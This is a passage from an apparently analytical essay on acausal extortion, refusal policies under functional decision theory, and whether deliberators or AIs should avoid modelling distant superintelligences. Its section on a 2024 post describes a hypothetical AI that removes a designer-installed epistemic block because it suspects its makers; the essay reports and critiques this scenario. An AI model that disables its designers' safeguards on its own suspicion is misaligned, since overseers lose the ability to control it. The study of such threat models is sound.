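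Arnold's advice is sound for the people he was addressing. None of their decisions depend on the answer, and they are unlikely to solve the problem, so they lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. Arnold accepts that people can do useful research on acausal trade, but he doubts that it is a good near-term goal for someone in distress. He compares the urge to keep going with wanting to text an ex at two in the morning.

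As a general argument, though, the dilemma treats thinking about the threat as if it were worrying about it. If the threat isn't real, worrying is pointless, but thinking may not be, since that is how anyone would discover it isn't real. If the threat is real, thinking about it may still be worth the danger, as research on lethal viruses can be.

An institution that has to settle acausal questions is in this position. In the earlier example, the panel's decision is worth 100 if humanity keeps the galaxies and 20 if it gives them up. Suppose that studying the question would improve the decision by 5 on average, perhaps by revealing a good trade or a flaw in an AI's goal, but carries some chance that an extorter will frighten the panel into giving up the galaxies, a loss of 80. Study is worthwhile if that chance is below 5/80, or 6.25%. For a private reader the gain is close to zero, so even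 a tiny risk justifies stopping. The numbers are invented, but whether the panel should study the question depends on how large the risk is and whether anything can reduce it, and Arnold's dilemma can't settle either.

An institution also can't rely on everyone to keep quiet. A long reflection would involve much of humanity, including many people who had already come across the basilisk. A smaller panel could try to screen its members, but it can't make them forget what they know, and the text used to train its AI assistants would probably include the argument. If each of a panel's fifty members had an independent 2% chance of raising the subject, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

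A reader of Critch's post asked whether he had consulted others before publishing it. The reader was concerned that when many researchers can each release an idea, the one who judges it safest decides for all of them.

If the panel forbids discussion of the argument, the person who breaks the rule may well be the most frightened member, and the others will hear the threat with no reply prepared. Something similar happened on a larger scale after 2010, when many people learned about Roko's basilisk from a site that had misunderstood it.

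## Does a policy of refusing extortion make it safe to think about extorters?

The simplest reply a panel could prepare is a refusal policy, under which it never gives in to an extorter, whatever the threat. If X can predict this, X has nothing to gain by threatening the panel, and the panel can study X as closely as it likes. The policy also protects the panel if it mistakenly concludes that an extorter exists, because it won't comply with the imagined demands.

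The best-developed argument for refusing comes from functional decision theory. It works well against the kind of blackmailer the theory's inventors describe, but X may be a different kind.

### A blackmailer who checks first

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, even she can't stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she first predicts whether the victim would pay on receiving a blackmail letter, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim would. Her predictions are always right.

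A causal decision theorist who receives the letter knows that the program is already running. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so he pays. An evidential decision theorist also pays because, once the letter has arrived, learning that she had paid would be much better news than learning that she had refused. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay, so she sends letters to both. Either would have spent money beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

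A functional decision theorist treats the blackmailer's prediction as depending on her own decision procedure. If that procedure leads her to pay, the blackmailer predicts this and runs the program, and she loses $1,000. She loses nothing if it leads her to refuse, because the blackmailer then never runs the program. She therefore refuses, and she would reason the same way with the letter in her hand, which is why the letter doesn't come.

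The argument survives some error in the prediction. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer will mistake a refuser for someone who would pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000, so the functional agent refuses even in the unlucky case where the letter has come by mistake. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, and above that she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, probably a slip for 0.11%.)

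So functional decision theory recommends refusing only when this prevents enough threats to be worth the occasional disaster. In the earlier example, the panel valued keeping the galaxies at 100, giving them up at 20, and keeping them while X torments simulated people at −200. Let *e* be the chance that X wrongly expects a refusing panel to give in, and punishes it when it doesn't. Refusing is then worth 100 − 300*e*, which is more than 20 as long as *e* is below about 27%. But if X threatens a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 300, *e* has to be below 0.008%. Under a strict refusal policy, the panel refuses whatever *e* is, so X can't make it give in with bigger threats, but the panel may do very badly if X often makes mistakes.

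### An agent that declines to repair itself

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* why an AI that starts out with causal decision theory may not notice and remove its own vulnerability to blackmail.

In one thought experiment, an AI has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once the virus was released, the AI would have a day to prevent the crash by paying $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the AI is sure to pay.

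A causal AI can protect itself if the researcher doesn't yet have its code. It sees that rewriting itself as a refuser will cause the researcher to find a refuser's code later, so it makes the change.

In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's original code. The AI still has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides, and the researcher works out what an AI with that code would do with the chance. If the AI is the kind that would become a refuser, the researcher will leave it alone. But a causal AI treats the modelled AI as something separate that its own choice can't influence. It considers two possibilities:

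- The modelled AI becomes a refuser. Then the researcher will hold back whatever the real AI does.
- The modelled AI stays as it is. Then the virus is coming, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

Becoming a refuser doesn't help in either case, and in the second it does harm. So the causal AI leaves itself unchanged, the researcher predicts this, and the AI pays. If the causal AI were certain that the modelled AI would also stay unchanged, it would pay up to $49 million to stop somebody else from making it a refuser.

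Choosing a policy in advance doesn't solve this problem by itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of causal decision theory that picks the best policy before looking at any evidence. An AI using it refuses when the researcher takes its code after that choice, but still pays in retro blackmail. To refuse there, the AI must also treat its choice as determining what every copy of its procedure does, including the one the researcher is reasoning about.

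This AI can stop the virus by paying the researcher, but nothing the panel does with the galaxies can stop X from doing anything. A panel that considered only the causal effects of its choices would see no reason to comply and would keep the galaxies without needing a policy of refusing extortion.

The exception is a deliberator who thinks they may be inside one of X's simulations. X can watch what they do there and punish them for it, so complying might prevent harm. X must also have already modelled the deliberator to run the simulation, so the case closely resembles retro blackmail. An AI assistant that started out using causal decision theory might give in, and it would see no reason to become a refuser beforehand, so its designers would have to make it one from the start. People are probably less exposed, because X would have to model their earlier selves closely enough to predict who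 would later become a refuser.

An evidential panel has a different problem, because it might begin its study intending to refuse and finish it ready to comply. Before the panel knows much about X, refusing suggests that X foresaw the refusal and never made a threat. Once the panel is convinced that X has threatened it, refusing suggests instead that punishment will follow.

### Refusing at a known loss

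Many philosophers find it hard to accept that someone should refuse to pay after the blackmail letter has arrived. Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, gives an extreme example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain you'll never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because by then you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

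William MacAskill makes a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, whose predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the person would take Right. She left a note with her prediction, which was Right. Under functional decision theory, the person should take Left, because someone who reliably takes Left would almost certainly have found no bomb there and saved $100.

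MacAskill thinks every decision theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the best option if you know exactly what each one will bring. A person who takes the bomb violates this principle, and so does a victim who refuses to give in when they know for certain that the program is running.

Abram Demski replied that a decision problem should include how people come to be in it. The story implies that nearly everyone disposed to take Left never sees a bomb, and he would judge the policy by its results across all cases, including those without a bomb. Other defenders reply that Guaranteed Payoffs gives bad results in other problems. Suppose a driver finds you dying in the desert and will rescue you only if he predicts that you'll pay him $1,000 in town. Once you're in town, you're certainly better off keeping the money, so the principle tells you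 to keep it. If you follow the principle, the driver predicts that you won't pay and leaves you to die.

The argument continues. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends functional decision theory by stressing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same procedure. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) complains that the LessWrong community often makes philosophical errors, especially about decision theory.

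The critics accept that it can be good to be a refuser. MacAskill suggests judging acts and dispositions separately, so that paying could be the right act even though the right disposition is to refuse. Schwarz would give an agent enough pride that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit. Refusing would then be rational even for a causal agent, because the agent would be getting something it wanted.

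Their objection is weaker in X's case, because X never sends a letter. The panel refuses without knowing whether X will punish anyone, so it never chooses a certain loss. If the panel becomes almost certain that X will punish it for refusing, it should ask why X is threatening a panel that X could have predicted would refuse. The most likely explanation may be a mistake in the panel's own reasoning.

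But the critics' alternatives are also less useful against X. MacAskill judges dispositions by what they cause, and the panel's disposition has no causal effect on X. Pride might work, but in the example the panel would have to value it at more than 220, the difference between 20 and −200, and at more still if X threatened something worse. A panel whose job is to discover what matters would then start with one very strong value that somebody had chosen for its effect on extorters.

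*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that worries somebody might threaten to kill many people or destroy its paperclips, so it changes its own goals to make giving in enormously unpleasant. This works only if potential blackmailers can at least partly observe the change. X can't observe anything about the panel, so the panel doesn't need to convince anyone that it would refuse, but it does need to be disposed to refuse.

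### An extorter who doesn't check

The blackmailer in mechanical blackmail leaves refusers alone because she has decided to check first. Suppose she could instead decide to run the program whatever she predicts. Her victim could refuse everyone, or could refuse blackmailers who check and pay those who don't. With the same sums of money, and the blackmailer's payoff first, the results are:

| | Victim refuses everyone | Victim pays blackmailers who don't check |
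|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer checks first | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Blackmailer runs the program regardless | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 | $1,000, −$1,000 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. In one, the victim refuses all threats, and the blackmailer checks the victim's policy first and so makes none. In the other, the blackmailer makes the threat whatever the victim's policy is, and the victim gives in. Functional decision theory favours refusing only if the blackmailer's decision depends on the victim's policy, which gives a blackmailer a reason to avoid that dependence. Each side would therefore like its own policy to be the one the other has to take as given.

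X loses something each time a panel refuses, so it has less to gain from threatening every panel. If nearly all panels refuse, X does better by checking first. But if enough of them give in, X might threaten even the firm ones. With the earlier numbers, X expects to gain 22 per panel if 30% comply, even though it punishes the other 70%. It could save resources by sparing panels that would always refuse, but then more panels would have a reason to become firm, and fewer would comply. So X might punish a firm panel to keep the others obedient. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a similar effect among agents who can see one another, in which carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible but may also make others less willing to cooperate.

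A panel that refuses would then have to accept that X might torment simulated people because the panel refused. It could reply that complying would make extortion more rewarding, and so lead to more torment elsewhere. The strength of this reply depends on how many other panels would refuse for the same reason. If more than two-thirds of those that would have complied do so, the compliance rate falls below 10%, and X no longer gains by threatening them.

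But it is unclear which panels this panel's decision represents. MacAskill argues that whether two machines run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret them, so there may be no fact of the matter. He gives the example of an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and none wherever the first shows one. The two are doing the same sum if the minus sign marks positive numbers in that country, but not if it has its usual meaning. It must be even harder to say whether two committees run the same algorithm.

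Poor prediction can weaken both a policy of refusal and acausal extortion. MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning and might just know that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. An ordinary blackmailer could choose her victims in this way and then see who paid. Refusing wouldn't protect a victim from being chosen, because her choice wouldn't depend on that victim's decision. X couldn't do the same, because it never sees who complies. If X knows only that 30% of panels like this one give in, it can't tell whether this one did, so the panel gains nothing by complying. X is dangerous only if it predicts individual panels well, and then it can also recognize the ones that will refuse.

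### Is it a threat or a hard bargain?

A panel can't refuse all extortion unless it can recognize extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same basic payoffs as bargaining over a trade, since both sides do better by agreeing than by letting the worst happen. They differ in the default, or baseline, and people disagree about what that baseline is.

Suppose a distant agent, Z, is simulating a billion happy people. The panel works out that Z will continue the simulation only if humanity sets aside a galaxy for something Z wants. Whether this is extortion depends on the baseline, and may also depend on what Z would have done otherwise.

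| Baseline | Z would have kept the simulation going anyway | Z would have ended it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| What Z would do if it had never considered the panel | Extortion | Trade |
| What Z is doing now | Extortion | Extortion |
| What Z ought to do, if it owes these people their lives | Extortion | Extortion |
| What Z ought to do, if it owes them nothing | Trade | Trade |

A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* favours a moral baseline, on which extortion means demanding payment for something you should do anyway. On this view, you may sell food, but not to a starving family you ought to give it to. The commenter also says that a wife who demands money for being faithful is an extorter, but that she may accept money if she would otherwise have divorced her husband. That example seems to mix the moral baseline with the question of what she would otherwise have done.

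If the panel defines extortion too broadly, it may refuse to give up a galaxy to save a billion people, even though it would have gladly made that trade. It may also define extortion too narrowly and give Z what it demands in return for something Z was going to do anyway, which encourages others to make the same demand. Even the baseline in the first row can give odd results. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency technically extorts an egoist, who would by default have walked past, yet most people are better off with such a law.

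Some writers avoid the baseline by asking whether carrying out the threat would hurt the agent making it. This test would identify most extorters, but it would also count a buyer who turns down a reasonable price to get a reputation for toughness. An extorter could also change its own goals to pass the test. If X made itself enjoy tormenting others, it would enjoy carrying out the threat, and stopping would look like a favour to the panel. To detect this, the panel would have to ask what X would have wanted if it had never thought of extorting anyone.

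Many supporters of logical decision theories would rather not define extortion. They hope that an agent following a good decision theory will refuse whenever refusing makes the other agent less likely to threaten. This seems right in Z's case. If Z would otherwise have kept the simulation going, a panel that Z knows will refuse loses nothing. If Z would have ended it, refusing saves nobody, and the panel should consider the deal. But to find out which is true, the panel must study Z's motives in detail, so a policy meant to make such study safe would require more of it.

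### The no-blackmail equilibrium since 2013

Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could yet describe a no-blackmail equilibrium dates from 2013. One is easy to describe in the small game above, where the victim refuses everyone and the blackmailer checks. Presumably, nobody yet had a general rule that would lead many kinds of agents to an outcome like this one rather than the one where the victim pays.

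Since then, researchers have shown more precisely why some agents give in to extortion and others refuse. But the explanation requires an agent to imagine its decision procedure giving a different output from its actual one. Soares and Fallenstein said in 2014 that no fully satisfactory account of this existed, and Yudkowsky and Soares still listed it as an open problem in 2017. Schwarz objects that a mathematical falsehood, once supposed, may imply anything at all, and MacAskill calls the theory a promissory note until someone provides the missing account.

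A later proposal, which LessWrong users credit to Yudkowsky, is to give in to unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose that in a game of chicken, two drivers who crash lose 100 each. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, both get 0. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each on average. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time, so they crash only 3% of the time. The committed driver then gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, slightly less than from the coin toss.

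This is much better than never swerving, but it helps the panel little. X's fair share of the galaxies is presumably nothing, so the panel would have to comply rarely enough for X to expect no gain. In the earlier model, that means less than 10% of the time when the prize is 100 and about 0.1% when it is 10,000, which is almost the same as refusing. In other cases, the panel would need some idea of what was fair, which raises the problem of baselines again.

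It is also unclear whether this rule would stop threats. One critic pointed out that an extorter has the same incentive as its target to adopt a policy that ignores the other side's policy. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. Nobody seems to have produced the general description that Yudkowsky wanted.

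### Holding a policy and announcing one

People often announce policies of refusing extortion. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which gives no source, the major Western powers all signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain have kept it. The countries that paid had reasons to sign and different reasons to pay once terrorists had kidnapped their citizens.

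A government can deter an ordinary kidnapper by announcing a policy of refusal, even if it isn't sure it will keep its word. X never hears the panel's announcement. It predicts what the panel would do after years of study, with new members and perhaps in a state of fear. The announcement therefore matters only if it changes the people who make it, for example by making it embarrassing for them to back down.

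Some people keep resolutions that have become painful, out of pride, habit or loyalty to their earlier selves, but a group has more ways to fail. Members leave, and their successors may not feel bound. A faction may decide that the case in front of it isn't really extortion, which is easy when nobody agrees on a definition. If a panel has a 0.1% chance of abandoning its policy in any year, it has about a 9.5% chance of doing so within a century. That is just low enough to make threats unprofitable if the panel controls a prize of 100, but far too high if the prize is 10,000. Better decision procedures could lower the risk, but the policy would have to be extraordinarily reliable to protect a long reflection that controlled the galaxies for centuries.

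An AI could probably stick to such a policy more consistently than people can, and X might find it easier to verify this by modelling the AI. But that wouldn't help much if frightened people could overrule the AI, and an AI that nobody could overrule would be dangerous if it mistook a fair trade for a threat.

Refusal also has no effect on the other hazards of modelling distant agents. In probable environment hacking, the simulator may never demand anything, so a rule against giving in to threats would never apply. The rule would not protect any conscious beings that the panel created inside its models while trying to find out whether X was bluffing.

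## Can deliberators protect themselves by not modelling potential extorters?

A refusal policy stops only attacks that depend on someone giving in. A panel that never thought about X, or anything like X, would also be safe from probable environment hacking, and it would not create conscious beings inside its models. In the earlier model, this is the only kind of panel that X can never gain from threatening, however large the prize.

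Arbital recommends this kind of ignorance for AIs. It says designers should not let an AI model alien civilizations that might contain superintelligences unless they are extremely confident that the AI is robust and shares human values. It exempts fully autonomous AIs, which it calls Sovereigns. No known task requires any other AI to think about distant superintelligences, so designers should probably find a way to build a first advanced AI that "does not think about aliens, period". Yudkowsky also hoped for safeguards that would sound an alarm when an AI began to imagine distant superintelligences imagining how to hack it.

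Much of this advice carries over to deliberators. A panel drafting a constitution or dividing a health budget doesn't need to think about distant superintelligences, and neither do its AI assistants. But a panel deciding whether humanity should trade acausally does need to think about them, like a Sovereign and unlike a limited AI. It may even be deciding what a Sovereign will value. However, Arbital's advice would allow an AI to do this thinking only if people had excellent grounds to trust it, and nobody has such grounds for trusting a committee. The panel therefore lacks the robustness it would need to think about distant superintelligences safely.

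### Four strengths of avoidance

The panel could avoid distant agents more or less strictly.

| Policy | How it weakens X's position | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the topic entirely | The panel knows of no extorter, demand or threat | All acausal trade, and any ordinary question that leads to the topic |
| Study distant agents only in general terms | The panel can't infer what a particular agent demands or whether it would punish | Trades that require knowing a particular partner |
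| Model particular agents but ignore whatever they seem to demand | The panel's choice doesn't respond to the threat | Any trade the modelling reveals |
| Leave the modelling to a later, better-equipped body | The panel itself never becomes a good target | The delay, and the later body still faces the danger |

The second policy resembles the "behaviorist genie" described on Arbital, an AI that understands material objects and technology but models human minds only in a restricted way. A panel could similarly estimate how common distant civilizations are without working out what any one of them would do to people who refused it. Critch's search for norms that many distant agents might share is mostly this kind of study.

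Studying distant agents only in general terms can still be dangerous. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom discusses how much "cosmic host" to expect, meaning roughly the powerful agents whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. He imagines a fair quantum coin toss that decides whether a simulator comes to exist. If it does, it runs vast numbers of simulations, so we might think there is about a 50% chance that we are in one. If both results occur, as the many-worlds interpretation implies, simulated people might greatly outnumber everyone else, and the chance could be much higher. A panel could follow this reasoning without modelling any particular simulator and still come to suspect that it is in a simulation, which is the first step in probable environment hacking.

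The findings would also be hard to check, which is a good reason not to give up a galaxy because of them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, a would-be science with nothing to experiment on.

The third policy differs from refusing extortion because the panel ignores offers as well as threats. It therefore doesn't have to decide whether Z, the agent simulating a billion happy people, is threatening it or proposing a trade. The panel could still use its models for other purposes, such as checking whether anyone already occupies the galaxies or whether its own AI is easy to manipulate. But its members would have to set aside a demand they understood and perhaps feared, and X would have to expect them to succeed.

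Yudkowsky's 2010 advice to leave acausal trade to a friendly AI is a version of the fourth policy. The policy's value depends on how much safer the later body would be. In the earlier example, study improved the panel's decision by 5 on average, while giving in to an extorter made it worse by 80. If the present panel has a 10% chance of giving in, studying now is worth 5 − 8 = −3. If a later panel would have a 1% chance, studying then is worth 5 − 0.8 = 4.2, so waiting is worthwhile unless the delay does more than 4.2 of harm. A long reflection suits this policy because it avoids irreversible steps in the meantime. But somebody has to judge when the later body is ready, which is difficult without knowing what it will face.

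### Can a reasoner leave one subject out?

In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) defined the strictest policy as a limit on what an AI models. An AI with an epistemic exclusion would not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or would model it only in a restricted, less accurate way. Ideally it also wouldn't want to model that part, so it would keep the limit even if it could modify itself. At the time, nobody had investigated how to achieve this.

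Avoiding a model of just one thing is hard because most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything else very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. To predict the rest of the house accurately, the AI would probably construct something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose. He also imagines a brilliant mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to nine, so casting out nines shows that it is divisible by nine. The mathematician would have to overlook this method whenever 333 came up, and it is unclear what would happen if somebody asked them to calculate 3 × (100 + 10 + 1).

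One of the facts connected to distant superintelligences is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilizations when there are so many stars. Civilizations might be rare, short-lived or deliberately quiet. Each explanation is a claim about distant agents that also matters for ordinary reasons. If civilizations usually destroy themselves, humanity should be more careful. If they are common but quiet, the galaxies may not be free to take. Arbital acknowledges that an exclusion would have to suppress a question that an advanced AI would naturally consider, and counteract whatever made the answer useful to the AI's other goals.

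Yudkowsky thought an imperfect exclusion might be enough in practice, because designers have a particular danger in mind and can accept some loss of accuracy elsewhere. The panel might let its assistants estimate whether the galaxies are empty, but stop them from considering how any inhabitants would respond to a refusal.

Somebody still has to decide where to stop, which is hard without studying what lies beyond. A filter that removed every document containing "basilisk" would miss the same argument in other words. To recognize the argument in any form, the filter would have to understand it, so the panel would only have moved the dangerous knowledge into the filter. This may be an improvement if the filter controls nothing X wants. But if the filter's decisions affected what the panel did, an extorter could gain by influencing the filter.

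In a comment under Yudkowsky's page on probable environment hacking, Christiano wrote that if humans can imagine these scenarios, trying to prevent sophisticated AI systems from considering them seems "pretty futile". He was much more optimistic about straightforward ways to prevent the problem itself, and attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to different pictures of how sophisticated AI systems will work.

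His argument is strong against a total ban, especially if the AI is cleverer than the people who impose it, but weaker against a limit on how detailed the AI's models can be. Many people have considered Roko's basilisk without being able to predict what any superintelligence would do, and an AI could perhaps do the same if it never gave the subject much computing power. But the limit would have to hold even when the AI had good reasons to want more detail.

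### An AI that distrusts its own block

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a 2024 LessWrong post, describes how an AI might remove an exclusion even though it shares its designers' aims. Its designers gave it a narrow task and the goal of leaving humanity unharmed. It has become slightly more intelligent than they are, and they no longer understand the details of how it thinks.

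The AI reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a mysterious figure whose slow replies suggest the signals may come from beyond Earth. The AI realizes it is in a similar position. Humans can assume other humans are much like themselves, but the AI can't assume this about the people instructing it, so it has to check who they are. It then notices a strange block whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values. Its makers seem to have put the block there to protect it. But perhaps distant superintelligences have already taken control of the AI and installed the block, and are now pretending to be its makers. To rule this out, the AI removes the block.

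The AI now has to develop its own defences against manipulation by distant agents, and its designers have had no influence over those defences because they relied on the block. The post argues that designers would do better to build the defences properly from the start, since the AI would have no reason to undo them.

There are several reasons to doubt this story. An AI with a complete exclusion could not suspect distant superintelligences of anything, so this AI's exclusion must be incomplete. X has no causal contact with Earth, so it could have installed the exclusion only if the AI were in a simulation, or indirectly, by influencing the people who built the AI. An extorter also has little use for a target that can't think about the extorter. But the AI can't work through these doubts without removing the exclusion. An incomplete exclusion might therefore be worse than none, because it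 would draw the AI's attention to the subject and give it a reason to distrust its makers.

The post acknowledges that it gives only one scenario, that there are obvious objections to generalizing from it, and that it offers no way to build the defences it prefers. It shows how an exclusion could fail, but not that the alternative is easier.

A human panel could have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose new members discover a decades-old rule that forbids them to discuss distant civilizations. If no reason is recorded, they may suspect that some faction wanted to hide something. A full explanation would remove the suspicion but would also introduce them to the subject.

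### When free information does harm

A well-known theorem seems to count against every kind of avoidance. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a lone agent's decision, and raises it if the information has any chance of improving the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

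Suppose the panel has to choose which of two empty galaxies to settle first. One is worth 60 for certain, and the other is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Without more information, the panel should take the first and get 60. If a free survey can reveal what the second is worth, the panel takes the second if it is worth 100 and the first otherwise, for an average of 80.

In general, let *e*ₖ be the possible results of the survey, and let EU(*a* | *e*ₖ) be the expected value of act *a* after result *e*ₖ. Then

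max over *a* of Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) EU(*a* | *e*ₖ) ≤ Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) [max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*ₖ)].

The left side is the value of choosing now, when the agent must pick one act for all results. The right side is the value of choosing after seeing the result, when the agent can pick the best act for each one. The right side can't be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same act every time. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler quotes the statistician L. J. Savage's informal version of this reason: "the person is free to ignore the observation".

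*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post that examines the proof's presuppositions, says Good's conclusion is false as a general claim. The proof assumes that the agent will choose the best option after learning, that its preferences stay the same, and that it updates its beliefs by the standard rule. It also assumes that making the observation doesn't affect anything on which the success of the available acts depends. This last assumption matters most for the panel because X, unlike a galaxy, may behave differently if the panel knows more about it.

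*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) illustrates this kind of dependence with two firms that make the same product. When one player gains information, every player may react, so a player can be better off knowing less. As an invented example, suppose the price is 12 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If neither firm can see the other's output, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now let the second firm see the first firm's output before choosing its own. The first firm makes 6 units, because it knows that the second firm's best reply will be 3. The price falls to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9. The second firm earns 7 less than before, even though its information is free and accurate. Going back to 4 units wouldn't help, because it would then earn only 8.

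The second firm is in the same position as the countess facing the baron.

Information can also do harm when both sides move at once. Wheeler gives a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players don't know which of two equally likely states they are in. One version has these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| State and player 1's choice | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses M | Player 2 chooses R |
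|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, player 2 does best with L whatever player 1 does, because M and R each give her a high payoff in only one state. Player 1 therefore chooses B, and both get 2. If player 2 learns the state, she always prefers R in state 1 and M in state 2. Player 1 knows this and would get nothing from B, so he chooses T, and player 2 gets 0.3. She is free to ignore what she has learned, as Savage said, but player 1 has no reason to expect her to.

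The panel can lose in the same way. With the earlier values, a panel that has never considered X keeps the galaxies and gets 100. Suppose that after studying X, the panel has a 30% chance of giving in, and X threatens it for that reason. If X is bluffing, the panel now expects 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76. If X punishes every refusal, the panel expects 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−200) = −134. Studying X therefore lowers the panel's expected value by 24 even if X is bluffing, and by 234 if X punishes every refusal.

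Osborne distinguished lone agents, who can't be made worse off by knowing more, from players in games, who can. Wheeler thinks Osborne still concedes too much to Good, because a lone agent may not have exact probabilities. Wheeler himself would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, but wouldn't sell it for less than 90, so his probability is in effect a range from 10% to 90%.

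Information can make such a person less sure. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and somebody truthfully tells him whether "heads" and "Germany will win" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, his probability for heads becomes the same as for a German win, anywhere from 10% to 90%. If they don't match, it covers the same range. He was sure that heads had a probability of 50%, and either answer leaves him much less certain. He might then turn down a good bet on heads that he would have accepted before. The panel's probabilities about distant agents would presumably be at least as vague, and some of what it learned could make it less able to decide questions it had been ready to settle.

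### Should a well-designed agent fear information?

Some supporters of logical decision theories reply that the problem is how the agent responds to information, not the information itself. Yudkowsky has said he doesn't recognize updateless reasoning as "refusing to learn things or being terrified of information". An updateless agent responds to new facts in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to avoid learning them, though it may pass up what now looks like the best option.

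This works in the example of the two firms. An updateless second firm could decide beforehand to make 4 units whatever it saw the first firm do. If the first firm foresaw this, it would make 4 units and earn 16, because making 6 would push the price down to 2 and earn it only 12. Watching the first firm would then no longer put the second at a disadvantage.

Another participant in the same discussion treated fear of information as a useful warning. If an AI calculates that learning some true fact would make it worse off, it must expect to handle the fact badly in at least one situation. The AI or its designers could then correct its policy for that situation, if necessary with a commitment that binds it later. At worst, it could act as it would have in ignorance, so information should never hurt it. For the panel, this would mean studying X and then deciding as if it had never heard of X's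 demands, which is the third policy in the table.

Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for a perverse agent that punishes others simply because they have learned something. He thought such an agent would lose by its own standards, because behaviour that benefited it wouldn't be perverse. Roko's AI is close to this exception, because it would single out people for having considered the argument. If it hoped to gain by doing so, the updateless response would be to make sure it gained nothing.

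The argument describes an ideal agent, but the panel has to work with the members and assistants it has. If it finds that it would mishandle some fact, it still has to fix the problem, but it is right to avoid the fact until then. Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard something they have heard, but nobody expects jurors to always succeed. An AI might manage better. Even so, critics of updateless reasoning point out that an agent has to choose, when it knows least, what it will let itself act on.

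Some hazards also don't depend on how an agent uses information. If the panel's assistant simulates a conscious being in distress, or a hostile superintelligence that escapes the simulation, the damage comes from running the model. In Good's terms, the information isn't free. An updateless assistant might correctly decide never to run such a model, which would be a limited form of avoidance.

### What the panel loses by not looking

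If acausal trade works, a panel that avoids the topic can't take part in it. A distant agent has no reason to help a civilization that it predicts will never consider returning the favour. Suppose trade has a 10% chance of working and would be worth 50 if it did, on the scale where keeping the galaxies is worth 100. The panel then loses 5 on average by avoiding the topic. General study might recover some of this, since a panel could follow a simple norm without knowing exactly who would reward it.

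The panel would also be unable to check its own protection, because it could not ask whether its assistants were vulnerable to probable environment hacking, or whether a hypothetical deliberation was a safe source of an AI's goals. Outsiders could investigate for it, but the panel would have to accept their conclusions without understanding the reasons for them.

Avoiding the subject also leaves the panel unprepared if it comes up anyway. Its members would have to respond with an untested policy, or with none, while seeing the argument for the first time. X can predict this as well, so it can gain from a panel that is ignorant now if the panel is likely to learn about extorters before its decisions become irreversible.

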